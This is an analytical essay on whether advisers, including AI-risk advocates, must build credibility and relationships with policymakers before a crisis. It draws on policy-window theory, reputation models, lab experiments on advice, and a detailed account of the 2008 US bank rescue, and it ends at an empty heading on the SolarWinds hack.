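# Credibility and relationships with policymakers as assets built before a crisis

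## What does it mean to say that credibility must be built before a crisis?

Governments in a crisis take much of their advice from people outside the small group making the decisions, such as scientists, think-tank staff, company engineers, former officials and campaigners. People who hope to be among those advisers are often told to earn officials' trust years ahead, because nobody has time to earn it once the crisis begins. On this view, credibility with policymakers is an asset that a person or an organisation builds up in quiet years and draws on in bad ones. People who work on the risks of artificial intelligence have embraced the idea, since many of them expect governments to act seriously on AI only after something has gone badly wrong.

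Credibility here means an official's readiness to act on what a person or institution says without checking it. It depends on the official as much as on the adviser, so an adviser may have it in one ministry and not in another. A relationship is repeated contact from which an adviser and an official have learned what to expect of each other. The two often go together, but either can exist without the other. An official may act at once on a warning from a geological survey whose staff she has never met, and she may have lunch every month with a lobbyist whose figures she always checks.

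### Research as a store of assets

The term "assets" draws heavily on Allan Dafoe's *AI Governance* (2020), an essay on how research into AI policy could be useful. Dafoe, a political scientist then at Oxford, uses "AI governance" to mean how people make decisions about AI and which institutions would help them decide well. He proposes a model with two stages. Researchers first produce assets, which later, perhaps many years later, help someone make an important decision well. That person could be an AI researcher, an activist, a chief executive, a general, a diplomat or a head of state. The assets he lists are technical solutions, strategic insights, a shared perception of risks, a more cooperative worldview, competent and well-motivated advisers, and "credibility, authority, and connections for those experts". Unlike a technical solution, which works whoever presents it, the last items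 on the list belong to particular people, who have to be available when the decision is made.

Dafoe contrasts two ways of valuing such research. Under the product model, a funder pays for written answers to specific questions, much as a funder of COVID-19 vaccine research pays for a usable vaccine. Under the field-building model, most of the value comes from the work's effects on researchers and their field. The work brings varied expertise to the subject and makes researchers more competent. It also gives intellectual authority to people with thoughtful views on long-term risk, widens networks, and trains and places junior staff. Dafoe estimates that "perhaps ~80%" of the value of AI governance research lies in assets other than the written product. For technical research on AI safety, he puts the product's share higher, though still under half.

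Dafoe's 80% figure is a judgement, and he offers no data for it or method for reproducing it. It also covers all the field-building assets together, so it can't be used to estimate the value of a year spent earning officials' trust. Dafoe fairly notes that researchers have grant incentives to talk up their products, but people who build a field have a similar reason to talk up the field. He acknowledges that good written research may still be the best way to acquire the other assets, and that the product model fits better as a problem becomes urgent and calls for a text, such as the constitution of a new institution.

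Dafoe's main example is the attempt in 1945 and 1946 to bring nuclear weapons under international control. H. G. Wells had imagined atomic bombs in 1913, which helped the physicist Leo Szilard see the danger of an arms race early. But the negotiations depended on details that no one could have foreseen, from bargaining over Eastern Europe to the temperaments of Truman and Stalin. Dafoe concludes that useful experts must be on hand, be able to adapt, and have "trusted access" to the people with power. The example also shows a risk of such access, which Dafoe partly records. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American bomb project, had a near-monopoly on information about the weapons, and he used the standing this gave him to spread the mistaken belief that the United States would keep its nuclear monopoly for a long time. Officials' trust is valuable to an adviser, but whether it leads to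 a better decision depends on the adviser being right.

### Why the moment matters

The usual argument for preparing in advance comes from the American political scientist John Kingdon, whose 1984 study of policymaking in Washington introduced the policy window, a short period when a problem has attention and a large change in policy becomes possible. Such a change needs three more or less independent streams to come together. In the problem stream, attention jumps from issue to issue, often after a disaster. In the policy stream, specialists in and around government work over proposals. A proposal for major change can take years or decades to become acceptable, according to Paul Cairney's *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs* (2018), because many people have to criticise it, amend it and get used to it. In the politics stream, elections and shifts in public mood give officials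 a motive to act or take one away. Once the window opens, Kingdon wrote, "it is too late to develop a new proposal from scratch", so advocates wait around government with their solutions ready. Most windows close before anyone uses them, according to Cairney and Zahariadis's *Multiple streams analysis* (2016).

The argument that credibility must be built before a crisis is mainly about proposals and only secondarily about people. Trust matters because officials never have enough information to settle a question, so, according to Cairney and Zahariadis, they decide whom to trust and judge the risk on that basis. Trust also matters in the slow work on proposals, which advocates do over lunch, in circulated papers and at hearings. Established circles of specialists may resist less experienced advocates. However, some politicians enjoy fighting vested interests, and Cairney cites work by Peter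 Hall on rare British cases in which a crisis discredited the ruling ideas and made their proponents irrelevant. An adviser with strong ties to the people the public blames for a disaster could be in a worse position than one with no ties to them.

Dafoe and Kingdon differ on how useful a plan written in advance is. Dafoe predicts that any blueprint for controlling AI internationally, drawn up many years ahead, is almost guaranteed to fail, and he values planning for what the planners learn from it. In Kingdon's account, successful advocates have a worked-out proposal ready, though the difference is smaller than it looks because those proposals change a good deal before they are accepted. The difference still affects how much personal credibility matters. An unknown author can publish a plan that is usable largely as written and hope that an insider picks it up. But if every plan needs rewriting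 during the crisis, officials need someone they trust who can rewrite it.

### The claim as advocates make it

Gab Sherm's *The Pre-Positioning Problem* (2026) applies Kingdon's ideas to AI. Sherm offers a hypothesis to test, that advocates concerned about AI risks could better influence policy during an AI-related crisis if they prepared more beforehand and positioned themselves and their policies well. Elsewhere in the essay, Sherm claims more strongly that existing proposals, existing relationships and people whom officials already trust determine the content of crisis legislation "almost entirely". Sherm advises advocates to spend years building relationships with the congressional staff who draft laws, become a familiar source of expertise for committee chairs and agency officials, keep proposals short enough to anchor a negotiation, and circulate clear definitions of the problem before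 anyone needs them. Sherm thinks AI leaves less room for error than most causes, because a coalition that loses a vote on a stable risk can regroup over several election cycles, whereas AI may go from limited to dangerous within a few years. Industry, with more than 3,500 registered federal lobbyists on AI by Sherm's count, has already done much of this preparation.

The supporting cases are American laws that followed the September 2001 attacks, the 2008 financial collapse and the 2020 SolarWinds hack. Sherm admits that in all three cases the legislation came out of relationships inside government, which is a large concession in an essay for outside advocates. The cases may show that those relationships mattered, but they provide little evidence about whether a campaign group could have built similar ones.

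Other recent versions differ on who should prepare. Dave Kasten's *You yes you need a February 2020 checklist for AI policy* (2026) tells every AI policy organisation to keep a detailed plan for its one to three likeliest crises, update it twice a year, and build relationships with key figures, "their staffers, and their staffers' staffers". Kasten reports that people who expect drastic change within two or three years mostly have no plan beyond flying to Washington and talking to whomever they know. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a Chatham House paper that Sherm cites, is written mainly for states, international bodies and companies. It finds that the financial crisis chiefly empowered institutions that already existed, and it recommends ready-made treaty frameworks, stronger public AI safety institutes and back-channels between experts.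 The paper mostly supports preparing institutions, so it would be a stretch to cite it for the value of an individual advocate's friendships on Capitol Hill.

Anton Leicht, in *Against Wake-Up Calls*, doubts the assumption all these writers share, that a crisis will come and people will recognise it. Serious AI harms may become steadily more likely without producing an event that makes national headlines, and the effects on jobs may look marginal until it is too late to prevent them. Credibility could still be useful then, though mainly in ordinary policymaking. Policy windows can also open without a disaster. Cairney cites a Canadian analysis by Michael Howlett in which elections were the most frequent source of windows, and advisers can prepare for an election because they know its date in advance.

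The argument matters especially to longtermists, who give great weight to the far future. Dafoe wrote chiefly for them, and many regard AI as an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's potential. If the decisive period still lies ahead, the main task today may be to prepare for it, a position that 80,000 Hours describes in *The emerging school of patient longtermism*. But preparing leaves fewer resources for acting now. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of an essay by the philosopher William MacAskill discusses this choice for money, which people can invest for later or spend at once. Advisers face the same choice with their working hours, since a month spent becoming useful to a ministry can't also be used to campaign for this year's bill. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) offers a partial rule, which is to prepare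 now for problems that will arrive before far more capable AI can help solve them, or that will be too late to address by then.

### What counts as being heard

Sherm writes that groups with long-standing ties to staff tend to "get heard fastest". This could mean access, such as a meeting, a reply or a seat on a panel, or it could mean influence over what an official decides. Access is easy to count, but establishing influence requires knowing what the official would have done otherwise, and even the people involved often don't know that.

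*The invisible side of AI governance*, a 2026 essay by a co-founder of CeSIA, the French Center for AI Safety, reports that about 70% of the organisation's work is invisible to the public, much of it private memos and letters to a single policymaker. The essay attributes a list of important outcomes in AI governance to this sort of quiet work. A reader who works in the same French circles replied that CeSIA's actions seemed unlikely to have produced the results for which it claimed partial credit. The co-founder then edited the essay to state that CeSIA had not been in the room for the vast majority of those outcomes, but stood by a few specific contributions that others could check, such as amendments to an international reporting framework for AI companies. A colleague had also suggested that insiders may have been able to push for such outcomes only because of outside pressure.

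Credibility can come from a personal relationship or from an organisation's standing. A personal relationship weakens or ends when either person changes jobs. Institutional reputation belongs to the organisation and extends to whoever speaks for it, so a new employee of a respected agency can ring a minister's office on the first day and expect an answer. An individual cannot easily gain this kind of credibility by networking, but may gain it quickly by joining the right organisation.

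### Three claims in one

The advice to start early combines three claims, and a person could accept any one of them and reject the others.

The necessity claim is that officials in a crisis will not listen to people who have no earlier ties to them. One clear case of a stranger who reached officials after a crisis had begun, and changed what they did, would refute it. Such a case would not refute the milder claim, closer to Sherm's formal hypothesis, that ties improve the odds. Testing the milder claim also requires knowing about the well-connected people whom officials ignored, and histories of a crisis seldom cover them. Expertise complicates the comparison too, because advisers with long ties to government often know their subject unusually well, and officials may have called them for that reason. If equally expert strangers fare just as well, the ties made no difference.

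The slowness claim is that such ties take years to build. Newcomers who won officials' trust within weeks or months would count against it, and the CeSIA co-founder describes something like this: an adviser helps with whatever an official is working on, and "weeks or months later" the official calls with a question closer to the adviser's real concern. Wilkinson and colleagues give an institutional example. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre was new when the WannaCry ransomware attack came in 2017, but its technical credibility let it coordinate the response. However, the centre was part of GCHQ, the long-established signals intelligence agency, and may have inherited its standing. Much of the writing that people might cite for the slowness claim is about how long it takes to advance proposals or build institutions, and an official can learn to trust an adviser long before a ministry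 has hired a competent department. The years and decades Kingdon describes are the time a proposal needs. Winter and Bullock, in *Radical Optionality* (2026), assume that governments will need years to build the capacity to govern very powerful AI, and *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) makes the same point about legal and institutional safeguards.

The durability claim is that relationships built now will still be useful when the crisis comes. Testing it means checking whether the officials whom advisers cultivated are still in post, whether successors take over their predecessors' contacts, and whether a crisis moves the decision to another office. The CeSIA co-founder, who favours working with ministers' advisers over parliamentarians in France, concedes that access to the executive "most likely evaporates on election day". An organisation's reputation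 may last longer than personal ties, so evidence that those ties fade quickly would not show that the reputation does too.

The claims also interact. Suppose an adviser needs two years to earn an official's trust, and the official then stays in post for three more. An adviser who starts today will be ready for a crisis that comes between two and five years from now, but will have mostly wasted the effort if the crisis comes in year seven. If earning that trust takes only two months, the adviser can do other work until warning signs appear.

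## Why would an official rely on an adviser who is already trusted?

Officials often have to act on technical advice that they have neither the time nor the training to check. Suppose an epidemiologist tells a health minister that closing the ports will halve infections, and she has until the evening to decide. She can't rebuild the model behind his figure, and if she calls another expert, she may get a second figure and no better way to choose between them. She therefore has to judge the adviser as much as the advice, which includes guessing whether he cares about infections or about money for his institute.

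Having more time might not help officials judge evidence much better. According to *What policymakers want* (2026), from the People Lab, a research group at Harvard, policymakers who recommend programmes pay little attention to internal validity, which is how well a study's design supports its claim that the programme caused the result. They respond mainly to the size of the effect, and a large one makes them 28 percentage points more likely to recommend a programme. The lab suspects a halo effect, because the policymakers wrongly assumed that programmes with large effects also had sounder evidence. These findings concern programme evaluations rather than emergencies, but officials are unlikely to check a study's methods more carefully when rushed. If large effects impress officials whether or not the evidence is sound, they have good reason to care who supplies that evidence.

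### How officials say they choose experts

In *Identifying Trustworthy Experts*, Haynes, Derrick and colleagues (2012) asked 26 Australian policymakers how they find and assess public health researchers. Eighteen were middle- to high-ranking civil servants in New South Wales and Victoria. The other eight, whom the study counts as politicians, were four current or former ministers and premiers and four ministerial advisers. The team found them by asking influential researchers to name policymakers they had seen using research. The sample therefore leans towards officials who already listen to academics and provides little evidence about those who never do.

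More than four-fifths of the civil servants said they would look for a new expert mainly through people they knew, starting with colleagues in their own department and their counterparts in other governments. One explained that she could fill a committee within a few days by going through the members of earlier ones. Nobody mentioned a formal procedure. A fifth of the civil servants thought this was a problem, and one complained of seeing "the same old researchers" on every committee. Open tenders didn't necessarily bring in new people either, because civil servants encouraged researchers they had already worked with to apply.

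Politicians used their networks too, but six of the eight also relied on the media. One said that "a high media profile is worth more than 10 pages of publications", and an adviser had no idea how to find an expert who wasn't prominent in the press. An expert can therefore come to a minister's attention without having met any officials. Cold calls were less effective. Two ministerial advisers avoided unsolicited meetings with researchers, and one listed the questions such a call would raise: "Who are you? What standing do you have? Do I trust your advice?" Civil servants were more open to approaches from strangers. They also briefed ministers on any researcher who had secured a meeting, so a researcher who went straight to the minister still depended on the department's opinion.

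Haynes and colleagues group the qualities the policymakers valued into competence, integrity and benevolence. Competence included academic standing, knowing how government works and giving usable advice. All eight politicians and two-thirds of the civil servants preferred researchers with a solid understanding of government. Integrity meant independence and faithful reporting of the research. Six of the politicians also wanted to know that a researcher was sincere and not angling for funds. One minister said of people who oversold their own cause, "you don't go back to those people twice".

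Benevolence here means commitment to the policy the official is pursuing, or at least a willingness not to attack it in public. Once the government had settled on a direction, policymakers seldom worked with researchers who were not "on our side", and they kept people who might criticise the government at a press conference out of confidential discussions. This is hard to reconcile with their wish for fiercely independent advice. An official's trust therefore depends only partly on accuracy, and an adviser may lose it by being right at an inconvenient time.

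These are officials' own accounts of their habits, and Haynes and colleagues warn that the interviews probably exaggerate the importance of personal contact, since people naturally described the part of the work they did themselves. One civil servant said that one well-connected researcher could not carry a large policy through, because too many other people had to approve it. Interviews also cannot separate the effect of a relationship from that of expertise, which requires field trials with legislators. They do show a strong preference for people who have delivered before, as civil servants tended to go back to researchers who had given them timely, accurate work.

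### How accurate service builds trust

Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, explained formally why relying on a trusted adviser can be rational. In his basic model, an official has to act on a fact that her adviser knows and she doesn't. The adviser reports the fact, truthfully or falsely, and faces no direct penalty for lying. The official acts, then learns the truth. They repeat this with new facts, and some decisions matter more than others.

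The official doesn't know what the adviser wants. He may be well-intentioned and want the decision she would make if she knew what he knows, or he may be self-interested and want to steer her away from it. His assurances don't help her tell which, because either kind of adviser would give the same ones, so reliability "can only be communicated through actions". Sobel assumes that a well-intentioned adviser always tells the truth. Morris drops that assumption in *Political Correctness* (2001) to study well-intentioned advisers who distort their advice.

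If the official catches the adviser in a lie, she knows he is self-interested and stops listening. So a self-interested adviser has to weigh what a lie would gain him today against what he could gain later by keeping her trust. He gains more by serving her well when little is at stake, but more by lying and losing her trust when a decision is important enough or few decisions remain. Sobel calls this cashing in on a reputation.

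An official may be right to listen to a trusted adviser even when she can foresee that he may act in his own interest. Accurate reports are useful to her whatever his motive, and a self-interested adviser who is protecting his reputation provides many of them. Sobel points out that this gives two people a reason to maintain a long working relationship without a binding contract.

A simplified example makes the growth of trust easier to see. All its numbers are illustrative. Suppose that the official begins with 50% confidence that her adviser is well-intentioned. A well-intentioned adviser is always accurate, and a self-interested one is accurate 80% of the time. (Sobel's self-interested adviser chooses when to lie, so a fixed rate is a simplification.) If p is her starting confidence, q the self-interested adviser's rate of accuracy and n the number of accurate reports so far, with no inaccurate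 ones, Bayes' rule gives her new confidence as

p / (p + (1 − p)qⁿ)

The term qⁿ is the chance that a self-interested adviser would give n accurate reports in a row. As n grows, that chance shrinks, and the official becomes more confident that the adviser is well-intentioned. Her confidence reaches about 75% after five accurate reports and 90% after ten. It falls to zero if she detects one distortion, because a well-intentioned adviser would never distort a report.

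| Accurate reports | Starts at 50%, q = 80% | Starts at 20%, q = 80% | Starts at 50%, q = 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 20% | 50% |
| 5 | 75% | 43% | 56% |
| 10 | 90% | 70% | 63% |
| 20 | 99% | 96% | 74% |

In the right-hand column, the official suspects that a self-interested adviser would be careful and mislead her only one time in twenty. She then learns little about her adviser from ten accurate reports, because a self-interested one would probably have given them too.

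Calendar time doesn't appear in the formula. Ten reports that the official can check raise her confidence as much over ten weeks as over ten years, and a decade of friendly meetings adds nothing if the adviser never tells her anything she could later find to be false. This counts against the simplest version of the slowness claim, that ties take years to build. But an adviser can't always produce checkable reports. Someone who warns of a rare disaster may wait decades for events to confirm or refute the warning, and will have to earn trust on other subjects in the meantime, much as the co-founder of CeSIA recommends. Good work on those subjects may show that an adviser is honest, but it is weaker evidence that he understands the disaster.

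The fall to zero after one distortion also depends on the unrealistic assumption that honest experts never make mistakes. Benabou and Laroque's *Using Privileged Information To Manipulate Markets* extends Sobel's model to advisers whose own information is unreliable. The public then can't easily tell a lie from an error, so opportunists can mislead people repeatedly "without ever being fully found out".

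In the illustrative example, suppose that a well-intentioned adviser is accurate 95% of the time instead of always. Ten accurate reports now raise the official's confidence from 50% to about 85%, and one wrong report cuts it to about 58%. The adviser then needs roughly eight more accurate reports to return to 85%. This assumption is more lenient toward honest advisers who are sometimes wrong, but also toward dishonest ones.

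### Why a crisis tests that trust

A trusted adviser has the most to gain from misleading an official during a crisis. In an ordinary month, a self-interested adviser might win a small contract for his friends by slanting a report, but during a financial collapse, one false assurance could save their bank, and he may not care whether the minister ever consults him again.

In the illustrative example, there is still a 10% chance that the adviser is self-interested after ten accurate reports. A self-interested adviser would mislead the official on one routine question in five, so the risk that any one routine report is distorted is about 2%. If he is certain to mislead her in a crisis, the risk rises to about 10%. It would be 50% for a stranger with a 50% chance of being self-interested. The official is therefore right to prefer the adviser she has tested, but she should trust him less in a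 crisis than she did before it.

The trusted adviser has that advantage over the stranger only because a self-interested adviser would probably have slipped at some point in the ten reports, though a more patient one might not have. *Reputation Pays* (Salonen and Wiberg, 1987) applies Sobel's idea to politics. In its example, a board, such as that of a trade union club, fills a post five times. Each time, it can choose a safe candidate, who is worth half a unit to it, or an able one, who is worth a whole unit if he follows the board's preferred policy and nothing if he follows the opposite one. The board thinks there is a one-in-three chance that the able candidate shares its preference, so if it were filling the post only once, it would choose the safe candidate.

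Over five terms, the board does better to appoint the able candidate. If he secretly prefers the opposite policy, he still follows the board's for the first three terms because he wants to keep the post. He follows it with a probability of one half in the fourth term and does as he likes in the fifth. Both kinds of candidate behave identically during the first three terms, so the board still puts the chance that he shares its preference at one in three. It benefits from those terms anyway, because good behaviour is valuable to it even from someone who is pretending.

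An adviser who expects a large crisis and means to use his influence when it comes has every reason to keep a spotless record until then, so his record will look the same whether his intentions are good or bad. This is a problem for the advice to build credibility before a crisis. An official can learn more from how an adviser behaved when a self-interested person would have been tempted to mislead her. Someone who gave her accurate figures during a bitter budget dispute, even though it hurt his own employer, has passed a harder test than someone who has only supplied background briefings.

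In principle, two people can test whether to trust each other by starting with small matters and moving on to larger ones. *Starting small to communicate* (Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay, 2020) analyses a case where the decision-maker has the hidden motive and the adviser worries about how she will use what he tells her. When the possible conflict of interest is large, the best arrangement for both begins with low stakes that grow over time. The larger the conflict, the smaller the first stakes and the faster they grow. This result applies only loosely to an official who doubts her adviser. A crisis also disrupts the gradual approach because nobody can choose its size, and an adviser may go straight from minor tasks to advising on a national emergency.

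### Giving up a gain to stay credible

The people in these models are calculating, and real people might be greedier or more forgiving. *Fool Me Once* (Cooper, Hamman and Weber, 2020) tested how real people behave, using 690 participants in a laboratory at Florida State University. Each group had five investors and one adviser. In every round, each investor chose whether to keep 7 tokens or join a project. Those who joined received one token for every investor taking part, plus the project's quality, a whole number from 0 to 5. If all five joined, each received more than 7 tokens when the quality was 3 or more, exactly 7 when it was 2, and fewer when it was lower.

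The adviser saw a private estimate of the project's quality, which was correct 80% of the time in most versions of the experiment, and recommended investing or not investing. He earned 10 tokens if all five invested and 2 otherwise, except when the quality was 0, when he earned 10 only if nobody invested. When the quality was 1, he could therefore profit from advice that would cost the investors money.

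The groups first played ten rounds without advice, and by the end only a quarter of the investors were still investing. The advisers then had 20 rounds to win them over. Of the 84 advisers in the four main versions, only 12 consistently recommended investing whenever it suited their immediate interest. Another 44 consistently chose not to do so in some of these cases, and the remaining 28 followed no steady rule.

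Advisers earned more by holding back some recommendations, up to a point. In groups that had been investing little, advisers who recommended the project only when their estimate was 2 or more were over twice as likely as other advisers to earn more than the median. Advisers who set a higher threshold did worse. The advisers had chosen their own rules, so luck or skill could explain some of the difference. But Cooper and colleagues also tested a version where a computer always gave the advice that served the adviser's short-term interest. Investors followed that advice 67% of the time, compared with 80% for human advisers in the basic version, and the advisers earned no more from it.

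The investors were fairly forgiving. When an adviser recommended a project that turned out to have a quality of 0 or 1, fewer investors followed his next two recommendations to invest. By the third recommendation, the effect had shrunk and was no longer statistically significant. This looks more like the example with honest mistakes than the one in which a single distortion ends all trust.

In one version of the experiment, investors saw the adviser's private estimate after each round, so they could tell a lie from an honest error, but this didn't significantly change anyone's earnings. People may judge an adviser by results and care less about why an error happened. The finding doesn't show that checking is useless, because investors in every version already learned the project's true quality. Giving advisers better estimates, correct 90% of the time, raised both sides' earnings by more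 than the drop in mistakes could explain.

The advisers influenced investors partly by helping them coordinate, which didn't depend on having better information. Each investor needed to know what the other four would do, and a recommendation gave all five something to act on together. When Cooper and colleagues showed the investors the same estimate that the adviser had seen, about four in five still followed a recommendation to invest, as in the basic version. Government departments also have to coordinate in a crisis, and an adviser they all trust may help them do so even without knowing more than they do. Similarly, some of the Australian politicians wanted well-regarded researchers because a respected name would help to persuade other people.

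The experiment is better evidence about how people keep credibility than about how they use it up. An adviser could gain at most 8 tokens by lying, and participants earned about $24 on average for 90 minutes. No round was suddenly worth a hundred times the others, as a crisis would be in Sobel's model.

### When an organisation's name is enough

For the last 20 rounds, each adviser moved to a new group of investors who had never dealt with him but were first shown a table of his earlier advice and its results. They used this record. When an adviser with no bad recommendations told them to invest, an average of 4.08 of the five did so, compared with 3.83 for advisers with one bad recommendation and 2.92 for those with two or more. Poor advisers might have kept giving poor advice, so Cooper and colleagues also looked at advisers who had received misleadingly good estimates by chance. Their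 new groups followed them less too. A record can partly substitute for personal acquaintance, and it can likewise lead people to trust an adviser less because of bad luck.

Officials rarely have such a table. A colleague's recommendation or the name of an adviser's employer is a rough substitute. An institution's reputation raises an official's initial confidence in its staff. If a statistics agency has sent her accurate figures for years, she may start with 90% confidence in an employee she has never met, as long as she believes that the agency chooses and supervises its staff carefully. The agency can also build its record faster than any one person, because many of its staff report to many officials at once.

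An organisation also usually has more to lose from a lie than an individual adviser does. In the repeated game that Cooper and colleagues analyse, restraint can't last into the final round, because by then there is no future trust left to protect. An adviser who is about to retire is in much the same position. His agency expects to deal with ministers long after the crisis, so it has reason to stop him from misleading them, unless it shares his aims.

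Experimental evidence suggests that officials judge a report partly by who produced it. UBC Okanagan's *Do think-tanks matter?* (2016) describes a randomised survey experiment in which the political scientist Carey Doberstein asked public servants in British Columbia to rate the credibility of policy studies. Many rated a study as more credible when it appeared to come from a university than when it appeared to come from a think tank or an advocacy group. *The Credibility Chasm in Policy Research* (2017) replicated and extended the experiment. In Public Health Post's *Do Think Tanks Matter?*, Doberstein notes that the press regularly covers think-tank reports, which may then "hit a brick wall" among sceptical government staff. Politicians told Haynes and colleagues that they looked for experts in the media, so publicity may be a better way to reach them than to reach the civil servants who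 brief them.

An adviser's employer can thus count against her. Officials who doubt campaign groups may also doubt an adviser who joins one, however reliable she is. In the illustrative example, an adviser who starts at 20% confidence instead of 50% needs about 16 accurate reports to reach 90%, rather than ten.

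## Who was heard in earlier crises?

If the necessity claim is right, nearly everyone who shaped the response to past emergencies should have had ties to officials beforehand, and capable strangers should have failed to influence it. The American bank rescue of 2008 is a good first test because the people who ran it have described in some detail whom they listened to and whom they turned down.

### The bank rescue of 2008

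The investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008. Within three weeks, Congress had authorised the Treasury to spend $700 billion on stabilising the banks through the Troubled Asset Relief Program (TARP). According to Sherm, Congress based the programme largely on a three-page proposal that the Treasury had drafted months before the crisis. Treasury officials say there were two documents, and that the three-page proposal was newly written.

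The older document was a ten-page memo called "Break the Glass", which two Treasury officials, Neel Kashkari and Phillip Swagel, wrote after the investment bank Bear Stearns collapsed in March 2008. According to Swagel (2009), it went through more than a dozen versions in March and April as they discussed it with colleagues and the Federal Reserve. It set out four options: buy the banks' bad mortgage assets, insure those assets, buy stakes in the banks, or refinance risky mortgages with a government guarantee. In Marketplace's *The man in charge of TARP* (2018), Kashkari described it as "No details just concepts". The memo openly listed the drawbacks of buying bad assets. *CNBC* (2013), a blog post about a broadcast on the memo, quotes one of these drawbacks: "No guarantee banks will resume lending." Bank Director's *Break the Glass* recounts that in April Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson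 took both men to present the plan to Ben Bernanke, the Federal Reserve's chairman. Paulson and Bernanke found it reasonable but shelved it because they saw no chance that Congress would agree.

The three-page document was a draft bill. Swagel says the Treasury sent it to Congress on 20 September. *Bank Capital, Phase 1* (Jester, Nason and Norton, 2018), by three other officials who worked on the rescue, gives the date as 18 September, the night Paulson and Bernanke went to warn congressional leaders. Both dates fall after Lehman's failure. Kashkari gave a similar account that October in the Penn Gazette's *A Rocket Scientist Leads the Bailout*, saying that the plan had begun as a contingency six to nine months earlier and that staff had worked out the details in the last few weeks. Sherm is right that the Treasury had prepared and that a short text anchored the negotiation, but treats the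 two documents as one.

| Stage | Sum | Main measure |
|---|---|---|
| Memo, April 2008 | $500 billion | Four options, of which Paulson preferred buying bad assets |
| Draft bill, September | $700 billion | Buying mortgage-related assets |
| Law, 3 October | $700 billion, in instalments | Buying assets, with a broad clause allowing other purchases |
| First programme, 13 October | $250 billion | Buying stakes in banks |

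The biggest change, putting government capital directly into banks, came after the law passed. Paulson disliked the idea of government owning banks, and Swagel believes that asking for it openly would have lost him every Republican vote in the House. But while Congress was still debating the bill, Bernanke, Jester and colleagues told Paulson that the government would probably have to inject capital. Markets kept falling, and the Treasury could not expect to hold even small trial auctions for the bad assets before December. Its staff had been working on a scheme to match private investment, but by then private investors had mostly disappeared. Officials wrote the terms of a new scheme in four days.

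The April memo contained the option that the Treasury finally used, but only as a concept. This is closer to Dafoe's view that planning is valuable mostly for what the planners learn than to the idea of a finished proposal waiting to be used. Paulson's earlier planning also fits Dafoe's view. In the Miller Center's *Financial Crisis of 2008 Oral History*, he recalls warning President Bush in July 2006 that a financial crisis was overdue. He talked about hedge funds and derivatives but not mortgages. Officials then spent months on scenarios but never focused on the short-term lending markets where much of the panic later took hold. Paulson still thinks the exercise had great value because people from different institutions learned to work together. He organised it, so he is not a neutral judge, but the claim is plausible.

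### Whom the Treasury listened to

Several outsiders influenced the Treasury, and most of those officials name already had standing there. Kashkari remembers Alan Greenspan, Bernanke's predecessor, telling him and Paulson in a phone call in January 2008 that this might be a once-in-a-century event. By Kashkari's account, it mattered a good deal that the warning came from Greenspan. The idea of buying bad assets came from people in the markets, who kept pressing it on officials. Paulson also consulted the investor Warren Buffett about the terms on which the government should buy into banks.

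Kashkari himself is a more awkward case. He had a close tie to Paulson, the person in charge, when the worst of the crisis came, but it was only about two years old. He barely knew Paulson when he phoned him in 2006 to ask for a job, according to Twin Cities Business' *Banking, Bailouts and Blind Spots*, though both men worked at Goldman Sachs. A year later, Kashkari protested that he knew nothing about housing, but Paulson gave him responsibility for housing policy anyway. At 35 he was running the whole rescue programme.

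Academic economists had mixed success. Many attacked the plan to buy assets and argued that the government should put capital into the banks, which it did a few weeks later. Swagel says their calls helped to support the switch, though he found their criticism "politically oblivious". He doesn't credit them with any part in the original decision to consider capital injections, which had been in his own memo since the spring. When academics suggested forcing banks' creditors to swap their debt for shares, he told them to spend more time in Washington. The Treasury did welcome academic experts on auctions, who helped to design a way to buy the bad assets. Swagel doesn't say whether officials already knew these experts. They may be the closest example in these accounts of strangers who were useful at short notice, but they were helping with a measure that officials had already chosen, and Paulson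 later cancelled the auctions.

Good connections didn't guarantee influence either. Martin Feldstein was president of the National Bureau of Economic Research, and his public call for a fiscal stimulus had strengthened the case for one inside the government. In March 2008, he proposed that the government lend all homeowners money to pay down their mortgages. Swagel calls this the one truly new proposal he heard in early 2008. Treasury staff took it seriously and studied how well the tax authorities collected on similar debts, but dropped it because there was little political support for spending the money.

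Even an official body could fail to get its proposal adopted. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), the agency that insures bank deposits, wanted the government to cover half of a lender's loss if the lender eased a mortgage's terms and the borrower defaulted anyway. Housing activists and the American Bankers Association endorsed the plan, but the Treasury opposed it as a hidden gift to investors. Treasury economists suggested tying the payments to local house prices, but the FDIC declined. Their idea went unused until the new Obama administration adopted it in February 2009.

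Some of those with the most at stake had little say. Struggling homeowners got no large programme in 2008, although activists lobbied hard for one. Wilkinson and colleagues add that many poorer countries hurt by the crisis had little influence over the international banking rules that followed it.

### What relationships did in Congress

The rescue also needed votes, and the participants do credit personal ties with helping to win them. Kevin Fromer, who handled the Treasury's relations with Congress, told the Miller Center that his team began introducing Paulson to members of both parties soon after his confirmation in 2006, which he thinks proved necessary. Negotiations over the stimulus in the winter of 2007–08 gave both sides practice in making a deal. Joshua Bolten, the White House chief of staff, agreed that Paulson had built the channels that made the rescue possible.

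Paulson also lost a relationship in those negotiations. An official or adviser who deals with many people can't always keep their word to all of them. Paulson had promised Richard Shelby, a senior Republican senator, that he would not raise the limit on the size of mortgages that two government-backed companies could handle, but he gave way when the leaders of both parties in the House insisted on raising it. He says Shelby "always thought I was a liar" afterwards and could hardly be in the same room with him.

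A rough comparison of the two House votes suggests that personal ties may help to explain the bill's first 205 votes but are a poor explanation for the 58 it gained four days later. The House rejected the bill by 228 votes to 205 on 29 September, then passed an amended version by 263 to 171. Paulson knew the same people on both days. The differences were the amendments and a fall in the stock market, with the Dow Jones index losing 777 points on the day of the first vote. Kashkari recalls members of Congress saying that calls from the public had run 99 to one against the bill before the fall and were roughly even after it.

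Paulson gives much of the credit to divided government. Democrats controlled Congress, so they would have shared the blame for a collapse. Many House Republicans distrusted Paulson, a member of their own party, because he had run Goldman Sachs. His contacts also could not get him the powers earlier. After Bear Stearns fell, he and Bernanke asked Barney Frank, the Democrat who chaired the relevant House committee, whether Congress would grant the powers. Frank said it would not unless they predicted a catastrophe, which might have caused one.

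Congressional staff did shape the details. They insisted that the government receive rights to buy shares in any firm whose assets it bought, a requirement Swagel thought made the auctions harder to run. This supports Sherm's advice to get to know the staff who draft laws, but it isn't an example of an outside group that had done so and benefited.

### The SolarWinds hack

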